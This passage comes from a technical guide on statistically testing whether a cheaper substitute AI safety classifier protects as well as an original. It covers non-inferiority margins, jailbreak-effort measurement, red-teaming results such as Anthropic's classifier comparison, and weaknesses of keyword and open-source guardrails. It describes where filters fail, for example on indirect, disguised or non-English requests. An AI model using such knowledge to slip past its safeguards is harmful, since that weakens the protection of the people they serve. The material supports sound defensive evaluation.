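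Suppose the tester runs 2,500 attacks through each classifier. The developer's stops 2,375, or 95%, and the vendor's stops 2,355, or 94.2%. The loss is 0.8 points, with an interval from about −0.5 to 2.05. Because 2.05 is above 2, the vendor's classifier fails, but it would have passed if it had stopped two more attacks.

Failing the test does not prove that the vendor's classifier is worse by 2 points, since the interval also includes zero, but an inconclusive result is not enough to accept the substitute. The host can run a larger test on fresh attacks, but it cannot keep adding attacks to this one until the result changes. It also cannot try one product after another without adjusting the test. If 20 products were each exactly 2 points worse, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass by luck.

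The size of the test depends heavily on the margin and on how good the substitute really is. These figures assume an original that stops 95%:

| Margin | Attacks per control if the substitute is equally good | If it is 0.5 points worse | If it is 1 point worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10,000 | 41,800 | Cannot pass except by luck |
| 2 points | 2,500 | 4,650 | 10,900 |
| 3 points | 1,110 | 1,670 | 2,730 |

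A substitute that is 1 point worse is within a 2-point margin, but it would pass a test of 2,500 attacks only about a third of the time. A host that expects the substitute to be slightly worse should therefore use a larger test.

### Shared attacks and related attacks

Running the same attacks through both controls can reduce the uncertainty. In the example, the developer's classifier missed 125 attacks and the vendor's missed 145. Suppose they both missed the same 75. Then their results differ on only 120 attacks, of which the developer's classifier caught 70 and the vendor's caught 50. A calculation that pairs the two results for each attack gives an interval from about −0.1 to 1.7 points, and the vendor's classifier passes. Pairing helps only if the two controls tend to miss the same attacks. The tester has to choose this method beforehand, because switching to it after the substitute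 narrowly fails would be cheating.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, uses paired comparisons with a 2-point margin and the same 2.5% error rate. Two points was the smallest margin its data could support, but the audit recommends a smaller one where a wrong action costs much more than a human review.

The formula also assumes that the attacks are independent, which is rarely true. Testers usually apply each jailbreak technique to several harmful questions, and a technique that works on one question often works on others. Suppose the 2,500 attacks consist of 250 techniques applied to ten questions each, and results for the same technique have a correlation of 0.3. Each detection rate is then only as precise as one estimated from about 680 independent attacks.

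*Stateful CARS* (2026) tested six AI agent variants on the same 15 tasks. Their average difference from the comparison system was zero, but four of the six failed the non-inferiority test, only because their confidence intervals were wider than the margin. Two variants of one configuration differed from the comparison system by the same amount in opposite directions. Repeating the tasks increased the number of runs, but there were still only 15 distinct tasks.

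*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) derives a non-inferiority test for two models that run on the same grouped data. Such methods still need many groups. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) cautions that the usual correction, which resamples whole groups instead of single results, cannot make a test with very few groups reliable. When questions are grouped by technique, the host should therefore ask for more techniques before more questions per technique.

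Harmless traffic needs a separate test. If the host would tolerate up to 100 more wrong refusals a day than the developer's 200, the margin is 0.05 percentage points, and the same formula gives a sample of about 84,000 harmless conversations. The host handles that many in less than half a day, so most of the testing effort will go into the attacks.

### How large a loss to allow

A margin of 2 points would let the miss rate rise from 5% to 7%, a 40% increase. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the host receives about 730 harmful conversations a year, and the number missed would rise from about 37 to 51. An attacker who can retry freely would have a 77% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, up from 64%.

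The same 2-point margin would be far looser if the original control were better. If the developer's classifier stopped 99% of attacks, a substitute that stopped 97% would let through three times as many. The host can avoid this by setting the margin relative to the original's miss rate. If the substitute may miss at most 20% more attacks than the original, the margin is 1 percentage point for an original that stops 95% and 0.2 points for one that stops 99%.

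The FDA bases its margins on the old drug's measured benefit. When it assessed reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack, it pooled the placebo trials of the older drug streptokinase. Streptokinase had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, or 2.1 on a cautious estimate. The FDA decided that a new drug could lose at most half of the cautious estimate, so the trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase.

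A margin can't be larger than the old drug's whole effect, because a sugar pill would then pass. AI tests can have this problem when the tester counts an attack as stopped whether the classifier blocks it or the model refuses it. Suppose the model alone refuses 94% of the test attacks, and adding the developer's classifier raises the share stopped to 95%. Removing the classifier would lower that share by only 1 point, and in a test with 2,500 attacks, having no classifier would pass about a third of the time.

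The FDA generally expects a tighter margin when a failure is irreversible, as when a model explains how to make a weapon. It accepts a looser one if the new drug has an important advantage, such as fewer side effects. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is stricter, because it does not let companies planning a trial justify a larger margin by citing advantages they only expect.

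The European rule suits AI safety better because a substitute filter's main advantage is often its lower price, which benefits the host, while any extra risk falls on people who have no part in the decision. In medicine, the patient who gets the weaker effect also gets the milder side effects.

The European draft also says that a company unable to run a trial large enough to rule out a meaningful loss should admit this instead of picking an "arbitrary achievable margin", one chosen because the available test can meet it. A host that can run only 300 attacks could show non-inferiority with a margin of about 6 points, but a substitute could then pass even if it more than doubled the number of misses. It would be more honest to report the interval and not claim equivalence.

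### A test that is too easy

A drug trial has *assay sensitivity* if it can detect a difference between an effective drug and a less effective one. Without it, two drugs can look alike because neither worked or because the trial measured their effects badly. An ordinary trial of a new drug has a built-in check, because a trial that cannot detect a difference will not show the benefit the researchers hope for. *Through the looking glass* points out that a non-inferiority trial lacks this check because finding no difference counts as success.

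A poorly run test therefore makes a bad substitute more likely to pass. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The host's test has the same weakness. If a routing fault sent a tenth of each classifier's attacks to the other, a substitute that was 2 points worse would appear only 1.6 points worse, and its chance of passing would rise from 2.5% to about 9%.

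A more likely problem is a test set made up of blunt requests, on which even the word list would do as well as the developer's classifier. Adding more requests of this kind would only make the host more confident in the wrong answer.

Where ethics allow it, the European draft recommends a trial with three groups, one given the new drug, one the old drug and one a placebo. If the old drug does not clearly beat the placebo, comparing the new drug with the old one can't show that the new drug works. Giving patients a placebo can be hard to justify, but nobody is harmed when a filter fails in a secure test environment, so AI testers have little reason to leave out the third group, which in their case is a test with no filter.

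The host's existing word list is a suitable weak control. It caught 40% of harmful attempts in its first trial, so the developer's classifier should beat it by about 55 points on a demanding set of attacks. Before the test, the host could require the lower end of the interval for this gap to be at least 40 points. If the lower end is below 40, the test is void, however well the vendor's classifier did. The tester should also run the attacks with no filter to find out how many the model refuses by itself.

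The word list is only a coarse check, though, because a test that separates 95% from 40% may still fail to separate 95% from 90%. With the developer's help, the tester could add a copy of its classifier with a more lenient threshold that stops about 90% of attacks of the kind in the specification. If this copy passes the non-inferiority test, the attacks are too easy or the grading is unreliable.

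A weak control can also show only whether the test covers the kinds of input that control handles badly. The word list does badly on disguised requests, so it can show whether the test contains enough of them. If none of the tester's controls has trouble with images, their results cannot show whether the test contains enough photographed pages. The tester could make a weak control for each important entry in the specification, such as a copy of the classifier that receives only typed text or only English.

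### An original that has changed

Most non-inferiority trials have no placebo group, so researchers assume the old drug's effect is about as large as it was in past trials. The FDA calls this the *constancy assumption*. It can fail when patients, doses or other treatments change. For example, ACE inhibitors repeatedly reduced deaths from heart failure in early trials, but doctors have since added other drugs to the standard treatment, and the FDA says nobody knows whether the old effect would still be present.

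If the host tested only the vendor's classifier in December and compared the result with the developer's 95% from September, it would similarly be assuming that the developer's rate had not changed. Attackers may have found new methods since September, so the developer's classifier might stop only 88% of current attacks, or retraining might have raised the rate to 97%. Running both classifiers on the same attacks in the same week avoids this assumption.

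Testing the two classifiers together can still mislead if the original has become worse. Suppose the developer's classifier now stops 70% of attacks and the vendor's stops 69.5%. A large enough test would show that the vendor's classifier is non-inferior to a control that misses 30% of attacks. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* makes the general point that such a comparison is useful only if the original is well established. The host should therefore set a floor as well as a margin. For example, it could require the developer's classifier to stop at least 92% of the attacks. If the developer's classifier falls below the floor, the host cannot use the result to support its claim and should tell the developer.

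If the developer has improved its classifier since September, the host has to decide whether it must match the version in the specification or the one that now protects the developer's customers. A contract might reasonably name the old version, but the host tells its own customers that they are as well protected as the developer's, and that is true only if the substitute matches the new version.

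### Losses that add up

Each new drug that passes a non-inferiority trial can become the standard for the next. If each is slightly worse than the one before, the losses accumulate, which researchers call *bio-creep*. Emerson warns in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* that a series of such trials could lead doctors to accept a drug that is ineffective or harmful.

Software changes faster than medicine, so the host could go through such a series in two years. It might replace the developer's classifier with the vendor's, then with a smaller version, then with one that runs on cheaper hardware. If each of five replacements is 1 point worse than the one before, detection falls from 95% to 90% and the miss rate doubles, even though every step was within the 2-point margin.

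*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends tying the margins at least partly to the first drug's own placebo trials. The host can do better, because a saved copy of software does not change. The developer or the trusted tester can keep a working copy of the classifier named in the specification and test every later substitute against it. The total loss then has to stay within 2 points, no matter how many times the classifier has been replaced.

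The attacks still have to be new each time, or the host's engineers will gradually learn to pass the test. If the archived classifier does badly on new attacks, it will set too low a bar. The 92% floor covers this case too, because the host needs a stronger reference once the archived classifier falls below it.

### Measuring the effort to break a control

Testers measure a detection rate on existing attacks. Real attackers change their methods until something works, so testers also measure how much time or money it takes to get past a control. That measurement would fill in the effort-to-evade entry, which the host had to leave as "Unknown".

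The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models, released six months apart, by how long an expert needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, the expert took 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with the other, about 40 times as long. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail test would have given all of them the same result.

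A test can also compare controls by how much it costs to find a jailbreak that defeats them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average cost of about $58 and $278 per universal jailbreak. Expert guidance raised the counts to 385 and 231.

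They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a minimum cost for those two. Even 1,000 random tries with no success are consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.3%. If a host's tester breaks neither the original nor the substitute, the test likewise gives only a minimum cost for each, and it would not reveal whether one control takes ten times as long to break as the other.

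The cost also depends on the attacker. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt an attack to the model's responses, so their figures do not apply to attackers who use such methods. The host should take the attacker's skills and budget from its specification and use the same testers, tools and rewards for both controls. Testers learn as they go, so half should start with the original and half with the substitute.

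*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures how long each attack takes to first succeed within a fixed budget, using the methods medical researchers use for survival times. These methods also include attempts that ran out of time. If a tester gave up after 40 hours, the analysis records that a break took more than 40 hours. Averaging only the successful attempts would leave this tester out and make the control look weaker than it is.

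Clymer and colleagues plot answers against hours because the time to the first success doesn't capture all of an attacker's effort. Two controls may both take ten hours to break once, but afterwards the attacker may get every answer without further work under one control and need new work for each answer under the other. The host should compare how long it takes under each control to get as many answers as an attacker needs.

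A non-inferiority test can also measure effort, with the margin set as a ratio. Suppose the host requires that breaking the substitute take at least half as long as breaking the original. If the two controls are equal and break times follow a simple exponential pattern, the tester needs about 44 successful breaks of each control. At seven hours per break, that is roughly 300 hours of expert work per control. Requiring at least 80% of the original time would raise this to about 420 breaks and 3,000 hours per control. Stronger controls would need even more hours because each break takes longer.

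### Anthropic's comparison of cheaper and costlier classifiers

The largest published comparison of this kind is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, in which Cunningham and colleagues replaced one system with another three times. They first replaced the *last-generation* pair of classifiers with the *exchange classifier*, a single classifier for both prompts and replies. Next came the *two-stage cascade*, in which a small classifier screened everything and a larger one checked suspicious exchanges. The final *production-grade* system screened exchanges with a probe of the model's internal activations, combined with a classifier for the suspicious ones.

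Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a *high-risk vulnerability* when a single attack got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Compute cost (last generation = 100) | Live traffic refused |
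|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The team built this version of the last-generation system for the comparison, which is why its refusal rate is lower than the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's first classifiers.

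The cascade was clearly cheaper, costing less than a fifth as much as the exchange classifier, and it refused about the same share of live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also describe its robustness as similar because the two vulnerability rates match, but those rates are based on only five vulnerabilities in one system and two in the other.

An exact conditional interval shows how little that is. If the two systems were equally robust, each of the seven vulnerabilities would have had a 72% chance of turning up in the cascade, because the cascade received 72% of the queries. Five of the seven (71%) turned up there, almost exactly as expected. The interval contains every ratio of the two rates for which a five-to-two split would not be surprising. The ratios and ranges below are this reference's own calculations from the published counts.

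| Comparison | Ratio of vulnerability rates | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade against exchange classifier | 0.99 | 0.16 to 10 |
| Cascade against last generation | 0.47 | 0.13 to 1.4 |
| Production-grade against exchange classifier | 0.57 | 0.01 to 11 |
| Production-grade against last generation | 0.27 | 0.006 to 1.8 |

A ratio below 1 favours the newer system. The cascade's vulnerability rate might be anywhere from a sixth to ten times the exchange classifier's, so their matching rates show "no significant difference" but are not evidence of equivalence. The comparison with the last-generation system is more informative because it makes it unlikely that the cascade is more than about 40% worse, although it does not quite show that the cascade is better. If the team had set a non-inferiority margin of 50% in advance, the cascade would have passed as non-inferior to the last-generation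 system.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because they are calculated as if every query were independent. A red-teamer may send thousands of queries while developing one attack, and a few skilled people may find most of the vulnerabilities. The red-teamer would be a better unit of analysis than the query, and there are far fewer red-teamers than queries.

The conditions also changed between systems. Starting with the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with marking guides, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It paid more for attacks that answered every question and less for those that answered fewer. The practice material probably made attacks easier to develop, while the lower rewards for partial success may have discouraged participants from submitting attacks that answered six or seven questions, which still counted as high-risk.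 The counts don't show which effect was larger.

The systems also protected different models. The last-generation system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production-grade system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 mattered much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

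The cascade looks less favourable when judged by the effort needed to find vulnerabilities than by its vulnerability rate. Its high-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find, less than the exchange classifier's did. The only attack on the exchange classifier that answered all eight questions took 100 hours, by the finder's estimate. No participant in the rewards programme found such an attack on the cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with automated tools and considerable work. In about 1,700 hours of red-teaming, participants found only one high-risk vulnerability in the production-grade system. It took 30 hours to find and did not answer all eight questions at the required level of detail.

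These results make it plausible that the cheaper systems are at least as good as the last generation. Proving that the cascade is non-inferior to the exchange classifier would take much more testing. With a margin of 40% more vulnerabilities, the same increase the host allows for misses, red-teamers would have to find about 186 vulnerabilities in each system. At the observed rates, that would take about 21 million queries per system, 37 times as many as the cascade received.

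Comparing such systems on recorded attacks takes less effort. Cunningham and colleagues also ran several classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with every threshold set to a 0.1% refusal rate. They excluded red-teamers whose work had been used to train the classifiers. This is close to the design the host needs, because every classifier is tested on the same attacks and allowed the same rate of false alarms. However, they chose the weights for each pair of combined classifiers on the same data they used to score it, which inflates the combinations' scores, although equal weights did nearly as well for the combination of a probe and a classifier.

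Recorded attacks cannot adapt to the control being tested. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying on automated tests alone can produce classifiers that do well only on those tests, and they recommend regular red-teaming by people. The host could use recorded attacks for the non-inferiority test and pay red-teamers to attack both classifiers for the same number of hours. If the red-teamers find two vulnerabilities in one classifier and three in the other, the host should publish the counts and hours but not describe the classifiers as equally hard to break.

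## Judging keyword filters and open-source classifiers as substitutes

A substitute can reach almost any detection rate if it refuses enough harmless conversations, so detection rates can be compared only at the same false-positive rate. Suppose the host's engineers download an open-source classifier. At its default threshold, it stops 95% of the test attacks, as many as the developer's classifier does, but it also flags 3% of ordinary traffic. At 200,000 conversations a day, it would refuse 6,000 harmless ones, while the developer's classifier would refuse 200. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the host receives about two harmful conversations a day, and the open-source classifier refuses about 3,000 harmless conversations for each harmful one received.

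### Matching the false-positive rate

For a fair comparison, a tester runs the open-source classifier on a large sample of the host's harmless conversations and sets the threshold so that only 0.1% of them score above it. The tester then runs the attacks at that threshold. Suppose the classifier now stops 70% of the attacks (another invented figure). The host has to compare this 70% with the developer's 95%. The shortfall is 25 points, and the margin allows 2.

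The sample has to be large because the threshold depends on the few conversations with the highest scores. Karne set each guardrail's threshold with 10,000 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate left 100 prompts above the threshold. A 0.1% rate would leave only ten, so a few odd ones could move the threshold a lot. The tester should also check the rate on a second batch of conversations, since a threshold fitted to one batch may give a different rate on another.

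Vendors and researchers often publish a single score that doesn't show the false-positive rate. A common one is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It averages over every possible threshold, including many that no host could use. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activations. Their average AUROC reached 0.962, but under tight limits on false positives, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across attack families. Limiting the false-positive rate can also change which of two products ranks higher. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a detector that otherwise trailed another ranked texts better when only false-positive rates below 10% counted.

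F1, another common score, combines the detection rate with precision. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a guardrail developer's comparison of its own product with others, reports F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.86 for two products on one robustness test. The first wrongly flagged 13% of harmless texts and missed 13% of harmful ones, while the second wrongly flagged 3% and missed 21%. If those rates held on the host's traffic, the first would refuse 26,000 harmless conversations a day and the second 6,000.

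Two classifiers with the same overall false-positive rate can wrongly refuse different people. Suppose 10,000 of the host's harmless daily conversations concern biology. If all 200 of the wrong refusals by the developer's classifier fall among them, it refuses 2% of those conversations. A substitute with the same overall rate might refuse questions about cooking and history instead. The host should therefore report the false-positive rate for biology as well as for all traffic.

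### What keyword filters catch and miss

A keyword filter has no threshold to adjust. In its first trial, the host's word list caught 40% of harmful attempts and flagged 2% of harmless messages. If the 2% rate holds for conversations, the list would block 4,000 harmless ones a day. To bring that down to 200, the engineers could count how many harmless conversations and how many attacks each entry matches, then delete the entries that match the most harmless conversations per attack. They could also block only messages that contain two or more listed terms. Either change would probably push detection below 40%.

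*Deep Ignorance* describes a quicker way to prune a keyword list. The project asked a language model whether each term was highly relevant to biological risk, with instructions to exclude general biology terms and words common in ordinary text. This suits a list for selecting training documents, but a host that borrows the method still has to measure how the shorter list performs on conversations.

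Keyword lists work best on blunt requests that use a rare technical name, correctly spelled. Such names seldom come up in everyday conversation, so listing them causes few false alarms outside the subject. A list misses synonyms, misspellings, disguised requests and requests in other languages, and it can't connect a harmless-looking question with the one before it.

Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, describe keyword blocking as producing few false positives but many misses, though they measured neither. The claim about misses is easy to believe, but the number of false positives depends on the word list. In the audit of hate-speech flags mentioned earlier, nearly 99% of one list's flags were wrong.

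*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) measures how well a keyword filter detects toxic online comments. The filter removed comments containing any of the ten words that best predicted toxicity in a simple statistical model. Of 1.7 million comments, about 100,000 were toxic, and the filter found about 33% of them. Of the comments it removed, 58% were toxic, which implies that it wrongly removed about 1.5% of the harmless comments. Its accuracy, the share of all comments it handled correctly, was nearly 95%. A filter that removed nothing would have scored about 94%, because only 5.9% of the comments were toxic.

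Few studies directly compare keyword filters with classifiers, and the closest ones do not concern biology. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. In a test with harmless texts that resembled attacks, the simplest word-based detector did well, while some more elaborate models caught almost nothing at strict false-positive limits. The word-based detector did not keep this advantage on a larger benchmark. Wang and colleagues tested one rule-based guardrail, which uses keywords to judge the model's replies to altered copies of a prompt. On average, attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time with this guardrail and 23.7% with none, though Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to the alterations rather than the keywords.

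### Blocking the whole subject

A much longer list could match the developer's classifier on safety. Suppose the engineers add several thousand ordinary biology words and apply the list to the model's replies as well as the user's messages. An attacker can avoid naming a bacterium, but it is harder to get detailed laboratory help in a conversation that uses no ordinary biology words. If the new list stops 96% of the attacks in a large enough test set, it passes the non-inferiority test on detection.

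It does so by refusing all 10,000 biology conversations a day, plus some on other subjects that contain a listed word. It refuses more than 50 times as many harmless conversations as the developer's classifier does. The list therefore fails the margin claim as defined at the start, which also requires a substitute to block no more harmless traffic than the original control. The host can still make the narrower claim that its service protects as well as the developer's but does not answer biology questions, though customers can check only the second part themselves.

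Whether the loss matters depends on the host's customers. If they are university laboratories, it would remove their reason to use the model. A host that serves law firms might lose only 20 legitimate conversations a day, and its broad list could then pass both tests. An assessor could read the whole list in an afternoon, and the filter would cost almost nothing to run. A broad list may be a better substitute there than an open-source classifier that refuses fewer people but misses three attacks in ten.

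Over-blocking can close other gaps too. If the list covers only English, the host can refuse conversations in every other language, and if it checks only typed text, the host can disable image uploads. Each refusal makes the service less useful but removes a requirement from the specification that the list could not otherwise meet. The host still has to test whether the list detects the subject when an attacker tries to hide it, since a broad list that misses disguised biology blocks harmless conversations while letting harmful ones through.

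Filters that recognise a subject by meaning may be harder to fool than keyword filters. Rzepka and colleagues built one for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls. A language model turned each of 86 permitted questions into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the software averaged these lists. The filter then refused any query too far from the average. With the strongest model, it still refused unrelated queries at a high rate after the researchers added export-control terms to them. A host could use the same approach to admit only queries on its customers' usual subjects. But the experiment tested whether the filter could tell if a query was on topic, so it is not evidence that such a filter can separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology.

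### Open-source classifiers on new prompts

Many hosts can't reasonably block a whole subject and will consider an open-source classifier instead. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts, which included public jailbreak collections, harmless conversations and a set that Young wrote for the study. Each classifier ran once on each prompt with its default settings. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of the prompts correctly. It scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones Young wrote.

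Only 145 of the prompts were new, 135 of them harmful and 10 harmless. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for this set, so chance can't explain a fall of 57 points. But the public set had a larger share of harmless prompts, about 500 of 1,300, and a classifier that flagged nothing would get all of those right, so it is fairer to compare only the harmful prompts. Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, which is just as large a drop.

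Young suspects that the classifiers saw the public prompts in training, but notes that the gap could also come from the style of the new prompts, which set harmful requests in a plausible context and avoided openly harmful language. Karne's experiment supports the second explanation. Two of the three versions of each request were newly written, so few of the prompts could have been in a training set word for word. Qwen3Guard still flagged 99% of the blunt versions and only 40% of the indirect ones. A classifier can therefore do well on new prompts if they are blunt enough, and a host that asks only for unseen prompts could still get an easy test.

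Young also suggests that the classifiers with the smallest drop may be better choices against new attacks. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Meta's LlamaGuard-3-1B from 60.9% to 51.0%. But both failed to clear about a third of the harmless prompts. A filter that refused a third of all messages at random would catch about a third of both known and new attacks, so its performance would not drop. Without matched thresholds, these two can't be called more robust than Qwen3Guard, which wrongly refused about 9% of harmless prompts.

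The study also found that two of the classifiers sometimes answered the prompt instead of judging it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses, a failure that a detection rate would not reveal. Some of these answers contained harmful material. The host's software needs a rule for responses that contain no verdict, because treating them as "safe" makes every one a miss. The software should also never show the classifier's text to the user.

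### Why the published results seem to conflict

Young's findings look hard to reconcile with *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, in which Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that at least one filter could detect nearly every jailbreak technique they tried. They tested ten published techniques against seven models and six filters, using 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. For example, they paired a request for bomb-making instructions with one for a history of bomb technology.

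Detection by "at least one filter" is an easy standard to meet when one of the filters flags everything. PromptGuard, a small open classifier from Meta, flagged all 417 harmless requests. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model acting as judge, was the next most sensitive filter and wrongly flagged 14%. LlamaGuard wrongly flagged 6% and let through anywhere from none to nearly half of jailbreak attempts, depending on the technique and the model. A host normally runs one filter at one setting, so it needs to know how often that filter catches each kind of attack.

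Xin and colleagues also point out that most of the techniques were designed to get past a model's own training rather than a filter in front of it. Their results are good evidence that a filter stops attackers who reuse published methods. Young's new prompts and Karne's indirect ones are closer to what an attacker who words requests carefully would write.

Cloud companies sell filters with their models, and Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared three such platforms without naming them. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. It finished the tests before 10 March 2025, using 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 public jailbreak prompts, with every filter on its strictest setting. The platforms' input filters blocked 53%, 91% and 92% of the jailbreaks. Of the two that blocked more than 90%, one also blocked 6 harmless prompts and the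 other blocked 131, including 95 questions about mathematics.

The table compares some of these results. The last column applies each false-positive rate to the host's 200,000 daily conversations. These figures are only a rough guide, because many of the harmless prompts were chosen to look suspicious, and ordinary traffic contains fewer of those.

| Test | Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmless refusals a day at that rate |
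|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, public jailbreaks | Platform 1 | 53% | 0.1% | 200 |
| Unit 42, public jailbreaks | Platform 2 | 91% | 0.6% | 1,200 |
| Unit 42, public jailbreaks | Platform 3 | 92% | 13.1% | 26,200 |
| Karne, indirect requests that the model answered | gpt-oss-safeguard | 55% | 1% | 2,000 |
| Young, all prompts | Qwen3Guard-8B | 82% | 8.8% | 17,600 |
| Xin and colleagues, harmful requests without a jailbreak | LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 12,000 |
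| Xin and colleagues, harmful requests without a jailbreak | o3 | 99% | 14% | 28,000 |
| Xin and colleagues, harmful requests without a jailbreak | PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 200,000 |

None of these filters met the host's specification of 95% detection at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The only one that flagged so few harmless prompts caught about half of the attacks, and it was already on its strictest setting. It wrongly refused one harmless prompt in 1,000, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.56%, or 1,100 conversations a day. The rows can't be ranked because each study used different attacks.

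Studies also differ in whether they count the model's own refusals. Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail set-ups against nine kinds of attack and reported both the share of attacks that passed the guardrail and the share that succeeded. When Llama Guard checked only the prompts sent to one model, it let 70.4% of the attacks through, but only 22.7% succeeded because the model refused most of those that got through. With no guardrail, 23.7% succeeded. A vendor could accurately advertise that more than three-quarters of attacks fail with this guardrail installed, although it lowered the success rate by only one percentage point.

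Tests of the same product sometimes give incompatible results. PromptGuard flagged every harmless request in the test by Xin and colleagues, but only 0.6% of harmless prompts in *GuardrailAgent* (2026). In *PromptShield* (2025), PromptGuard wrongly flagged 2.9% at its default threshold and caught 22.8% of prompt injections. At a threshold that limited false positives to 1%, it caught 12.8%, whereas its maker had reported 71% at that rate. Different test texts and product versions may explain part of this. How testers read the output also matters, because PromptGuard has separate labels for injections and jailbreaks, and the *PromptShield* test counted only the injection label. A detection rate can't be checked unless it is reported with the version, the threshold and the labels that count as a flag.

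### What a judge should ask for

An assessor who receives a vendor's detection rate should first ask who wrote the test attacks and whether the vendor could have seen them. A detector's rate on one public benchmark is a poor guide even to its rate on another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares fifteen prompt-injection detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%. One caught 72.2% of the attacks in one benchmark and 15.2% in a second, while another caught 20.1% in the first and 95.2% in the second. A vendor with results from both could publish only the better one.

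New attacks should also come from several writers. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service on scams and similar harms, using cases written by language models. The service caught 93.6% of the harmful cases written by Claude, 89.5% of those by Gemini and 67.9% of those by Qwen. The last figure rests on only 28 cases, so the true rate might be from about 49% to 82%. Even so, if one model writes every attack, the tester might measure how well the filter handles that model's style. The host could combine attacks from several models and from people with laboratory experience, and report the results separately.

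The attacks must concern the harm in the specification. A filter that catches scams or hate speech may have had no dangerous laboratory questions in its training data, and a filter can score well on average across ten kinds of harm while failing on one. The harmless test conversations should come from the host's own customers, which requires either the customers' permission or a way to run the test without anyone reading the conversations.

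A substitute needs a separate test result for each language, because an assessor can't predict from an English result which languages will fail. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the open classifier WildGuard missed 3.3% of a set of public jailbreak prompts and 79.7% of harmful prompts in Bengali, though the two sets also differed in content, so language may not explain the whole gap. The service in *SITO* did at least as well in Ukrainian as in English. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 17 of 18 guardrail models scored higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones. The exception, Llama Guard 4, had an F1 score of 69.1 in English and 57.4 in Chinese.

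The format of the text can matter as much. Wu and colleagues also tested filters on the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, which can contain dangerous material even when the model refuses. WildGuard's F1 score was 86.4 on prompts and 59.6 on reasoning. A host that shows customers the model's reasoning needs to test the filter on it. If customers use the model as an agent that runs tools, the host should also test the filter on records of those actions. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *UNIGUARD* that every public guardrail they tried became badly miscalibrated on at least one unfamiliar format, with an average gap of more than 30 percentage points between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A threshold that flags 0.1% of chats might therefore flag far more or far fewer agent records, so the tester has to set it separately for each format.

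The vendor should state the threshold as a number, since setting names can mislead. On the platforms that Unit 42 tested, the strictest setting was commonly called "low", meaning a low tolerance for risk. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025), a small student project, used a "strict" filter that blocked replies scoring at least 0.8 and a "mild" one that blocked replies scoring at least 0.5, so the "mild" filter was actually stricter. A classifier's instructions are also part of its settings. Young found that one model's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on how they were worded, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only a point.

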